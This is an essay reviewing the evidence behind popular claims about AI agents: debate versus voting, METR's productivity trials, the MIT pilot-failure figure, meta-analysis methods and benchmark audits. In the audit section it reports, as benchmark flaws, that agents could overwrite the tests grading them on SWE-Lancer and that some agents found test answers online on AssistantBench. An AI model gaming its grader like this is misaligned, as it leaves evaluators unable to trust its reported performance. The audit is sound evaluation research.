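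Wunderlich and colleagues had reported the opposite in May. They tested one larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Debate scored 70.0% and self-consistency 68.7% at what they considered comparable budgets. A third method, mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of models combines and rewrites the previous layer's answers, did best at 71.4%.

In the same month, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested two models of about eight billion parameters. It limited each method to generating 960 tokens per question (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Of the four combinations of model and task, debate did best on one, a three-answer vote on two, and a single answer on one.

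| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ferreira and colleagues, arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, harder academic questions | 64.3% | 70.0% | 68.7% |
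| Hu and colleagues, Llama, multi-step questions | 39.7% | 43.7% | 40.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama, grade-school maths | 81.3% | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| Hu and colleagues, Ministral, multi-step questions | 48.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, Ministral, grade-school maths | 90.7% | 79.3% | 74.7% |

The three teams may disagree partly because they measured budgets differently. Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers, but debaters also have to read one another's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Matching total tokens would have made debate look worse. Hu and colleagues capped the tokens each method could write, but debate used more of its allowance than voting did on the multi-step questions, which may partly explain its one win.

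Wunderlich and colleagues compared the methods at equal estimated running time. By their formulas and hardware figures, writing a token takes roughly 12 times as long as reading one, so the reading in a debate adds little to its estimated time. This is a reasonable measure if the user cares about time, but it doesn't fully explain their result, because their best debate beat their best vote with fewer answers. The debate used eight, from four agents over two rounds, and the vote used ten. Mixture-of-agents had 16 answers, which may have helped it, although the scores for voting had levelled off at around ten.

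Chance could explain more of it. A lead of 1.3 points on 1,000 questions is 13 questions, and Wunderlich and colleagues give a margin of error of about three points either way for each score. They also compared the best-scoring version of each method, which gave debate and mixture-of-agents more chances of a lucky high score, because those methods have two settings to vary and voting has only one. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the same pattern appears on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. This supports mixture-of-agents' larger lead somewhat, but debate's lead less.

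Diversity of models is an unlikely explanation, despite the name "mixture-of-agents", because every member of the mixture that scored 71.4% was a copy of the same Llama model. Ferreira and colleagues did test mixtures of different models, in 80 teams of three. These teams scored about one point lower when they debated than when the same three models gave nine independent answers that were counted as votes. Combining different small models was often worthwhile, but voting was enough to get the benefit without discussion.

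The choice of task may matter more. If a model makes the same mistake every time it answers a question, voting can't correct it, but a debater might notice it. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation helped most on hard questions, where accuracy rose from 8.4% with one answer to 17.4% with the largest computation budgets. On easy questions, it rose only from 94.4% to 96.6%. But these figures average over all their methods, so they don't show that discussion in particular helps with hard questions.

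In Hu and colleagues' data, Llama's three independent answers agreed on 127 of the multi-step questions. Debate corrected 17 of these answers that were wrong and changed 18 that were right to wrong ones. The abstract states that in 66% of the questions where debate helped, the vote had been unanimous and wrong. The counts in the paper give 36% (17 of 47), and reach 66% only if questions with a two-to-one vote are included. A reviewer who took the figure from the abstract would repeat the mistake.

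Debate can replace a right answer with a wrong one because models tend to adopt the majority's answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds. As a control, ten copies revised their answers without seeing the others'. In the worst case, debaters adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, and its accuracy was equal or lower.

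A testing error can also make debate look bad. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some transcripts grew so long that they filled the space the model had for text, and the model returned an empty answer, which counted as wrong. This affected only five of the 23 models, but it put debate 1.8 points behind voting on average. When the researchers reran those tests with more space, the gap disappeared. Earlier studies that reported poor results for debate may contain the same error.

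Qian (2026) sums up the dispute well in the background to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*: "Evidence that debate improves answers depends on the task, protocol, and baseline." A careful review could add that debate often beats a single answer, that for small models, voting on the same number of answers works about as well as debate, and that the best recent result in favour of debate is within its margin of error.

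Such a review should also mention that all these tests used short-answer questions or brief biographies, so they are weak evidence about teams of agents that write software, such as those Rasheed and colleagues reviewed. To judge the reports of better performance in that review, one would have to check how many gave the single agent the same budget as the team.

### AI tools slow experienced developers by 19%

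The second claim comes from a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do. The title of its 2025 paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, includes most of the conditions that people later left out when they repeated the claim.

METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between people could not explain the result.

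Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them about 20%. This gap of around 40 percentage points between belief and measurement may be the trial's most useful finding, because so much other evidence on productivity comes from asking people how productive they are.

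METR stated the conditions clearly when it announced the trial on its website. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the announcement on his blog, including the phrases "early-2025 AI tools" and "working on their own repositories". But the announcement continues with a sentence that is easier to repeat: "when developers use AI tools, they take 19% longer than without". Anyone who quotes only that sentence presents a result about particular tools as if it applied to AI tools in general.

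The press kept some of the context. Fortune contrasted the result with the developers' expectations ("Instead, the technology slowed them down") and made clear that this was one experiment with 16 people. In their synthesis of 321 sources, Johnson and Naimi write that "experienced developers on mature codebases were about 19% slower with AI assistance". They sensibly cite this as a reason to avoid claims about productivity that ignore context. They specify the type of developer and the type of code, but don't mention that the tools dated from early 2025, which was the condition readers most needed by the time the paper came out in September 2026.

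METR began a second trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

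METR regards these estimates as unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% admitted holding back certain tasks. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose another developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and two tasks of the kind just described. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no time savings from AI.

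METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they badly misjudged its overall effect. They may still rank their tasks well even if they overestimate the gain on all of them.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble reporting how long a task had taken. The ten returning developers are also not a random sample of the original 16, which is another reason not to treat the change from 19% more time to 18% less as a measurement of progress.

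People misreported the update in both directions. A blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), carried the headline "Developers Are Still 19% Slower With AI", which presented the old result as the new one. The post also described the comparison as one with "matched developers without AI access", when METR had randomised tasks and every developer worked under both conditions. Another post, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), responded to claims that the update showed an 18% productivity boost by noting that METR had called the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

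METR has since published several other measurements, but none repeats the original comparison. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI made them faster, with a median estimate of three times. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work, which is harder to judge, were between 1.4 and 2 times. People who use AI to do more low-value tasks can become much faster without producing much more of value.

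METR gives good reasons for doubting these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR examined seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. They could be right, since they were different people doing different work, but the trial's participants had been just as sure that AI was helping them.

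In another analysis, METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate how much time seven of its own staff saved with an agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. Estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. The estimates covered only tasks for which staff had chosen to use the agent, and the author treats them as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain.

Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. His estimate depends on assumptions about the quality of the code and how research output responds to it, and some of his colleagues disagree.

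METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace at which Anthropic's models improve had roughly doubled, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. The result also concerns a company's progress, which depends on much more than how long a developer takes to complete a task.

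The newest result comes from METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). METR gave all participants the same task, making a model-training script run faster, so they could not hold back tasks they preferred to do with AI. It randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

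The design solves one of the main problems with the February data, but both groups had AI, so the study estimates how much a newer model helps compared with an older one on a single task. Its result cannot replace the 19%, and multiplying the two to get an overall effect would make no sense.

A careful review in December 2026 would report that 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer on familiar projects when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. It would add that METR now believes developers are probably faster with AI, and that the size of the change is unknown. Nothing in the later evidence suggests that the original result was wrong for the tools tested, but it can't be used as an estimate for current agents.

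### 95% of company AI pilots fail

The third claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. In the first half of 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

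The summary contains two versions of the finding. The first is that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on their investment in generative AI. The second is that 5% of pilots built into companies' work are producing millions in value, while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. The two percentages refer to different groups, organisations and pilots, and use different standards for success, since a project could earn a modest return without making millions.

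The 5% seems to come from a part of the report that follows organisations from first interest to success. About 60% had evaluated AI tools designed for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had implemented one successfully. An implementation counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or on profit and loss.

All three percentages are shares of all the organisations, including those that never tried such a tool, but an organisation that never ran a pilot can't have had one fail. Among the 20% that did run one, a quarter succeeded (5/20), so the failure rate was about 75%. This is the critics' strongest objection, and it relies only on the report's own figures. A 75% failure rate is a different claim, though it would still be bad news for companies that sell these tools.

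Even 75% may be too high, because "failure" here includes everything short of the report's definition of success. A pilot still running when the researchers asked about it would count as a failure, and so would a tool that saved staff some time but had no marked effect that an executive could point to. Many companies don't measure how their software affects profit, so some of the tools counted as failures may have produced returns that nobody measured.

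The numbers are also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three organisations and 20% is about ten. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Neither the organisations nor the leaders who answered a survey at a conference were randomly sampled.

The report's details were more carefully qualified than its summary. According to a note on the limits of the research, the figures were directionally accurate and based on individual interviews rather than official company reporting, and organisations might define success differently. These caveats address some of the criticism about precision, but not the problem with the denominator.

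The figure also left out the most widely used products. The report found that nearly 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and that employees at many more were using their own accounts for work. The authors counted these tools separately because they mainly helped individuals and did not show up in company profits. This distinction may be fair for an investor, but someone who hears that 95% of AI pilots fail will probably not guess that the figure excludes ChatGPT.

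In August 2025, Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The article said that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue acceleration. That is a narrower test than the report's, which a tool could have met by saving money or improving productivity. The article also described the evidence as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while the report gives 52 organisations and 153 survey responses. An article that repeated Fortune's account could therefore get the sample, the outcome and the denominator wrong while citing a reputable outlet.

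Later surveys have produced very different figures, mostly because their questions were different. In a survey of about 800 business leaders that Wharton published in October 2025, roughly three in four reported a positive return on generative AI. These leaders were judging investments they may have approved themselves, and they didn't have to meet the NANDA report's standard of a marked and sustained effect. Neither result refutes the other, and the difference between them isn't evidence that AI projects improved during 2025.

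NANDA also had an interest in the report's diagnosis. The report attributed failure mainly to tools that do not remember or learn from their users, and recommended agents that do, connected by protocols including NANDA's own. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but readers who see only "MIT" in a headline might take them for the findings of a disinterested academic study.

A careful review could report that, in a small, unrepresentative group of organisations in early 2025, about one in 20 said they had put a task-specific generative AI tool into use with a marked effect. It could add that this was about a quarter of those that had piloted one. Most reviews of AI agents would do better to leave the figure out, because not all the tools were agents and the report gives no way to separate the ones that were.

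### How the claims outgrew their evidence

All three claims would pass a citation check of the kind described earlier, since the sources exist and contain the numbers. Anyone who opened the METR source would notice that the claim leaves out the date, because the date is in the title. For the NANDA report, the reader would have to read beyond the summary and check what the percentages are percentages of. A close reading of the debate source would show that the vote had fewer answers, but only a new experiment could show whether that mattered.

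Some repairs also take much more work than others. A reviewer can add back a date or a denominator in a few words. Budget-matched tests of debate took thousands of runs, and they still don't show what happens with larger models. METR has so far been unable to repeat its first trial properly because the tools became so popular, so there may never be a directly comparable update to the 19% figure.

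The original researchers were responsible for these problems to different degrees. Du and colleagues reported a real gain over single answers and included a small voting control. METR stated its conditions and published its follow-up with an explanation of why nobody should rely on it. The NANDA team put the broadest version of its claim in its own summary, so the journalists who repeated it did not distort the report.

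People can drop the conditions on a correction as easily as those on the original claim. Within weeks of METR's update, people began citing its 18% as a new headline figure. "Debate is no better than voting" is already too broad, since most of the evidence comes from small models answering short questions. About ten organisations are also too few to support the claim that 25% of AI pilots succeed.

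## Combining results measured in different ways

When experiments conflict, as those on debate between agents do, the method reviewers choose for combining the results can change their conclusion.

Researchers writing a review can group the findings by theme and describe each group in words. This works when the studies asked different questions, but it can't give the size of an effect. They can also count the studies for and against a claim, which statisticians call vote counting. Or they can do a meta-analysis, which averages the measured effects and gives more weight to the more precise studies.

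### How counting can mislead

Suppose five small studies each compare a team of agents with a single agent, and the team completes more tasks in all five.

| Study | Team's lead (percentage points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Weight in a meta-analysis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 12 | 7 | −2 to 26 | 16% |
| B | 8 | 7 | −6 to 22 | 16% |
| C | 15 | 8 | −1 to 31 | 13% |
| D | 6 | 5 | −4 to 16 | 32% |
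| E | 10 | 6 | −2 to 22 | 22% |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the studies found a statistically significant difference. A reviewer who counted significant results would report that none of the five studies favoured teams.

In a meta-analysis, each study's weight is the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error (SE):

weight = 1 / SE²

average = sum of (weight × lead) / sum of weights

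SE of the average = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Teams lead by an average of 9.3 points, with a confidence interval of 3.8 to 14.9. Together, the studies are good evidence that teams do better, though each was too small to show this alone. The vote count did not reflect that teams led in every study.

Counting every lead, whether or not it is statistically significant, gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested whether models did better when set to reason for longer. Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 of 36 comparisons behind that statement include ties as well as drops in accuracy. The count also doesn't show whether accuracy typically fell by one task or by ten.

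### Variation between studies and missing results

The formula above assumes that all five studies estimate the same true effect. This is rarely plausible if they used different models and tasks. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to vary from study to study, with a standard deviation called τ (tau), and changes the weights accordingly:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

As τ grows, the weights become more equal and the average becomes less certain. The average also becomes less useful to someone deciding whether to build a team of agents. If teams led by 9 points on average but τ was 10 points, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −11 to 29 points.

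Unpublished studies are harder to deal with because reviewers don't know their results. Suppose three more research groups ran the comparison in the table but didn't publish their results. They measured leads of −5, −2 and 0 points, each with a standard error of 6. Including these results would halve the average, from 9.3 points to 4.7.

Statisticians look for signs of such missing results. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes one method, which plots each result's distance from zero divided by its standard error. A sudden jump in the number of results at the threshold for significance suggests that researchers or journals left results below it unpublished. Statisticians can then model this selection to estimate what the average would have been without it.

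Adjusting for publication selection bias can greatly reduce estimated effects. Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine*, adjusted more than 68,000 meta-analyses. The median effect, measured in standard deviations, fell from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology, from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. They did not study computer science, where selection may work differently because a researcher can keep changing an agent's instructions until it beats the baseline.

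### Why agent results are hard to pool

Two agent studies may differ in the model, tools, computing budget, number of attempts allowed, benchmark version and scaffold (the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls its steps).

Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on nine agent benchmarks. Only two had results for four or more of the models they were interested in, tested with the same scaffold. They therefore ran their own tests, which involved 21,730 runs with nine models and cost about $40,000. They still could not control every variable, and found that some providers replaced the model behind a given name without notice.

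Testing budgets varied widely. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to show how much scaffolds matter, but the two agents also used different models, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffolds alone.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts, and a single score doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026), which runs the coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench, reported a three-way tie at 34.7% between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model solved 33 tasks on its first attempt, but only 13 of these were the same for all three. Together, the models solved 55 different tasks, or 58% of the benchmark. This combined score counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded,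 so a review can't fairly compare it with another agent's first-attempt score.

### Two scores for the same model

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists two success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in separate rows, 42.2% and 95.5%, and a review could easily quote either.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, explains most of the gap. The lower score came from the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with which the model solved 19 of the benchmark's 45 tasks. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model solved 35 (77.8%).

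The rest came from grading. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the question was ambiguous. The team accepted eight answers after checking them by hand, and removed a task whose data had disappeared from the web. This left two failures among 44 tasks, or 95.5%. (The counts are off by one, since 35 and eight make 43, unless the grader had already accepted one of the eight.)

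The leaderboard gives a hand-checked score, 95.5%, only for the Claude Code run. Checking CORE-Agent's answers by hand might have raised its score too, so the fair comparison is between the scores without hand-checking, which are 42.2% for CORE-Agent and 77.8% for Claude Code.

The effect of the scaffold also depended on the model:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
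| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models with the CORE-Agent scaffold but the worst with Claude Code. Reviewers often pool differences within studies, such as one model's lead over another, instead of raw scores, to remove the effect of an easy or hard benchmark. That wouldn't help here, because changing the scaffold turns Opus 4.1's lead over the other models into a deficit.

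Claude Code does not always help, either. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds on a different measure, the length of task a model can complete. Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with METR's standard scaffold, and GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex.

Researchers also choose what to count as a success. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 221 tasks based on 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right but only 78.0% of the papers, because a paper counted only if all its tasks were right. If each paper had four tasks and the agent had an independent 93.4% chance of getting each one right, it would get about 76% of papers right (0.934⁴), close to the observed 78.0%.

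Alizadeh and colleagues describe their results as a substantial advance on earlier agents, and give the best earlier score on CORE-Bench Hard as 51.1%, from Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent. Each CORE-Bench task covers a whole paper, so their 78.0% is more comparable to that score than their 93.4%. Six months earlier, Claude Code had already scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench, before any regrading. The distinction Alizadeh and colleagues draw between coding agents and older general-purpose ones may well be right, but a reader who saw only 51.1% and 93.4% would overestimate the progress between the two studies. Even the 78.0% and 77.8% scores come from different papers, models and grading rules, so their agreement is mostly a coincidence.

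### Audits of agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for finding faults in agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task only when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes an agent only when the agent has completed the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results.

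They then measured how much some of the faults mattered:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests miss some kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
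| WebArena | The grader accepts answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so reviewers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks that were popular and open to inspection, so the proportions may not hold for others. They also showed that developers can repair such faults. In CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, one kind of attack had counted as successful if a certain command merely appeared in a log. Fixing this removed an overestimate of about 33 points.

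Kapoor and colleagues found further problems by using a language model to search the records of their runs. In eight cases on the AssistantBench benchmark, agents had found the test answers online. A scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained some of the benchmark's own tasks as worked examples, which the researchers discovered only after paying for the runs, so they discarded the results. Across three benchmarks, agents had encountered an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

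The two audits share at least five authors, so they support each other less than they seem to. But a second team could easily confirm most of these faults by running the do-nothing agent again.

Meta-analysis does not correct for flawed benchmarks. It weights studies by their precision, so a study using a flawed benchmark with thousands of tasks would outweigh one using a sound benchmark with fifty.

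### A meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning

A pooled number can attract a lot of attention before anyone has checked it, as happened with one of the many meta-analyses of AI in education. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning performance (g = 0.867) and moderate effects on their perception of learning (0.456) and higher-order thinking (0.457).

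The measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.867 would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81% of students who didn't use it. Government Technology (2026) reported the paper's suggestion that governments could introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education.

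Six days after publication, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. Once they allowed for publication bias, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. *LLAMA LIMA*, a living meta-analysis of AI and mathematics learning (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), gives the adjusted effect as 0.37. An estimate can be well above zero and still too uncertain to rule zero out, so the reanalysis didn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students.

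Other critics reported a more basic problem, which was that the meta-analysis had numerous errors in the data taken from the original studies (*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*). They corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving the problems, then urged the journal to consider retraction.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, nearly a year after publishing it. The notice cited only "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions. Anyone who had relied on the paper couldn't tell from this which numbers were wrong or whether publication bias had played any part in the decision.

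By then the paper had spread widely. Riedman Report's *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn* (2026) reports about 280 citations in the first year and more than 500,000 reads, while Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports more than 500 citations. The citation counts probably differ because they come from different databases. Strohmaier and colleagues write that the reanalysis received "only a fraction of the attention" but give no count for it. The reanalysis came out six days after the original, so almost everyone who cited the original could have read the criticism first.

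The underlying studies had problems that no statistical adjustment could fix. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and another one, and found that most had not given the ChatGPT and control groups comparable teaching, so any gain might have come from the teaching rather than ChatGPT. Ben Williamson describes their work in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* (Code Acts in Education).

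### Whether other meta-analyses do better

O'Neill (2026) audited 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims. According to Code Acts in Education, he found that none pooled studies of a coherent subject or adequately checked for publication bias, and that in every meta-analysis the results varied severely between studies. He also found miscalculated or misinterpreted statistics.

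The audit is a preprint and covers only 14 papers, a small part of this literature. A much larger analysis by Bartoš and colleagues, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion. It examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Adjusting for that bias cut the average effect to 0.196, about a third of its unadjusted size, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.521 to 1.908, or from serious harm to very large benefit.

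Williamson concluded from these findings that the field's evidence was too contaminated to guide policy. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, replied that the criticism was entirely plausible but the problem was old. He said education researchers had been producing meta-analyses in large numbers for as long as he had worked in the field, and earlier attempts to raise standards had not solved the problem. If he is right, the speed of AI may have worsened the problem without causing it.

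Averaging the effects of different interventions can be reasonable if the aim is to learn how much they vary and why. Strohmaier and colleagues do this within a single subject, where they found weak evidence against publication bias. One of O'Neill's criticisms, that researchers treat "AI" as a single intervention when its effect depends on what students do with it, is therefore open to argument. The average does become misleading when someone uses it to predict what will happen in a particular classroom. An average effect of "using agents" that combined customer service, hacking and scientific research would be just as misleading as a prediction for any one of those uses.

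### How reviews of code generation score

The measurements closest to agent research come from *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (Chochlov, English and Buckley, 2026). It covers 30 reviews of language models that write code, and rates 13 as high quality, eight as medium and nine as low.

The reviews were scored on the DARE criteria, four questions that medical researchers developed for judging reviews. The criteria cover whether a review's rules for including studies were clear and appropriate, whether its search was likely to have found the relevant work, whether the reviewers assessed the quality of the included studies, and whether they described those studies adequately. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and a total of at least 3 counts as high. The reviews' average total was 2.45.

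On the third question, 22 of the 30 reviews scored zero because they made no attempt to separate good studies from bad. Five of those 22 were among the 13 reviews rated high overall, since full marks on the other three questions give a total of 3, which is enough for a high rating. Someone choosing reviews by their overall rating could therefore pick one of these five.

DARE covers a review's procedures, but not whether the reviewers copied the numbers correctly, whether their citations support their claims, whether they combined the results sensibly or whether the models were still in use. A meta-analysis with the data errors that critics found in Wang and Fan's paper could still score four out of four.

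The 30 reviews are also likely to be better than a survey picked at random, because Chochlov and colleagues read 61 candidates in full and dropped 28 of them for lacking a systematic approach. The scores depend mostly on Chochlov's judgement, though his two co-authors each checked five reviews and largely agreed with him.

### Rating the certainty of a claim

GRADE, the scale that Dantas and colleagues used, rates how much confidence the combined evidence justifies in one particular claim, whereas a quality score rates a study or a review. In medicine, evidence from randomised trials starts at High and evidence from observational studies at Low. Raters lower the rating for any of five reasons: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (from different people or treatments, for instance), imprecise estimates and likely publication bias. They can raise it for reasons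 such as a very large effect.

For the claim that a model does better in a scaffold built by its own developer, the evidence from CORE-Bench and METR could start with a rating of High, because the researchers gave both scaffolds the same tasks. This does much of what randomisation does in a trial.

- **Risk of bias.** Each CORE-Bench score comes from a single run. For the two Sonnet models, the leaderboard also shows that the CORE-Agent scores came from a higher reasoning setting.
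- **Inconsistency.** Three models did better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code and one did worse, and METR found no advantage for either company's scaffold.
- **Indirectness.** The tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and the companies have since released newer models.
- **Imprecision.** Opus 4.1's nine-point loss amounts to four tasks out of 45.
- **Publication bias.** The CORE-Bench team learned of the result because an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, got in touch about it. Someone who had found no difference might not have bothered.

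The rating drops one level each for inconsistency, indirectness and imprecision, which brings it to Very Low. A narrower claim, that Opus 4.5 did better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, deserves more confidence. The difference was 36 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 17 to 54. Moderate would be a reasonable rating for this claim, since each pairing was run only once.

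GRADE fits software experiments poorly in some respects. Its starting levels depend on whether researchers randomly assigned people to treatments, whereas an agent can attempt the same task under both conditions. Indirectness is a bigger problem, because a drug stays the same for decades but claims about current agents rest on tests of older ones. Strict raters would therefore mark down almost every claim. Dantas and colleagues rated most of their claims Very Low, which does little to help readers choose between them.

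The scale can also rate a simple demonstration too low. Only one team reported that agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's tests, so raters who wanted several consistent studies might call the evidence weak. But anyone with the original version of the benchmark can check this, and a single success proves that an agent can get a perfect score without solving any tasks.

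## Keeping a review up to date

Ratings of certainty also go out of date. A claim about agents might deserve a rating of Moderate when a review is published and a much lower one a year later, once companies have replaced the models the claim was based on. Usually another team then writes a new review from scratch, whereas the team behind a living review revises its own.

### How a living review works

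Living reviews come from medicine, where Elliott and colleagues proposed them in 2014 to narrow the gap between research evidence and practice. In 2024, Akl and colleagues extended the PRISMA 2020 reporting guideline to living reviews in PRISMA-LSR. Strohmaier and colleagues followed both papers in LLAMA LIMA, their living meta-analysis of generative AI and mathematics learning, which has gone through six versions since January 2026.

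They give examples of ordinary reviews that aged badly. A survey of ChatGPT in mathematics education came out in February 2025 but covered studies only up to May 2024, so it discussed mathematical weaknesses that later models had mostly overcome. A meta-analysis published in November 2025 relied on a search from a year earlier, which had found only three experiments on generative AI in secondary school mathematics.

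The team behind a living review announces how often it will search for new studies. It also needs a rule for when new evidence justifies changing the conclusion, such as when the interval around the average comes to include zero or a certainty rating changes. Without one, the team can revise its conclusion when it likes the new result and wait for more data when it doesn't.
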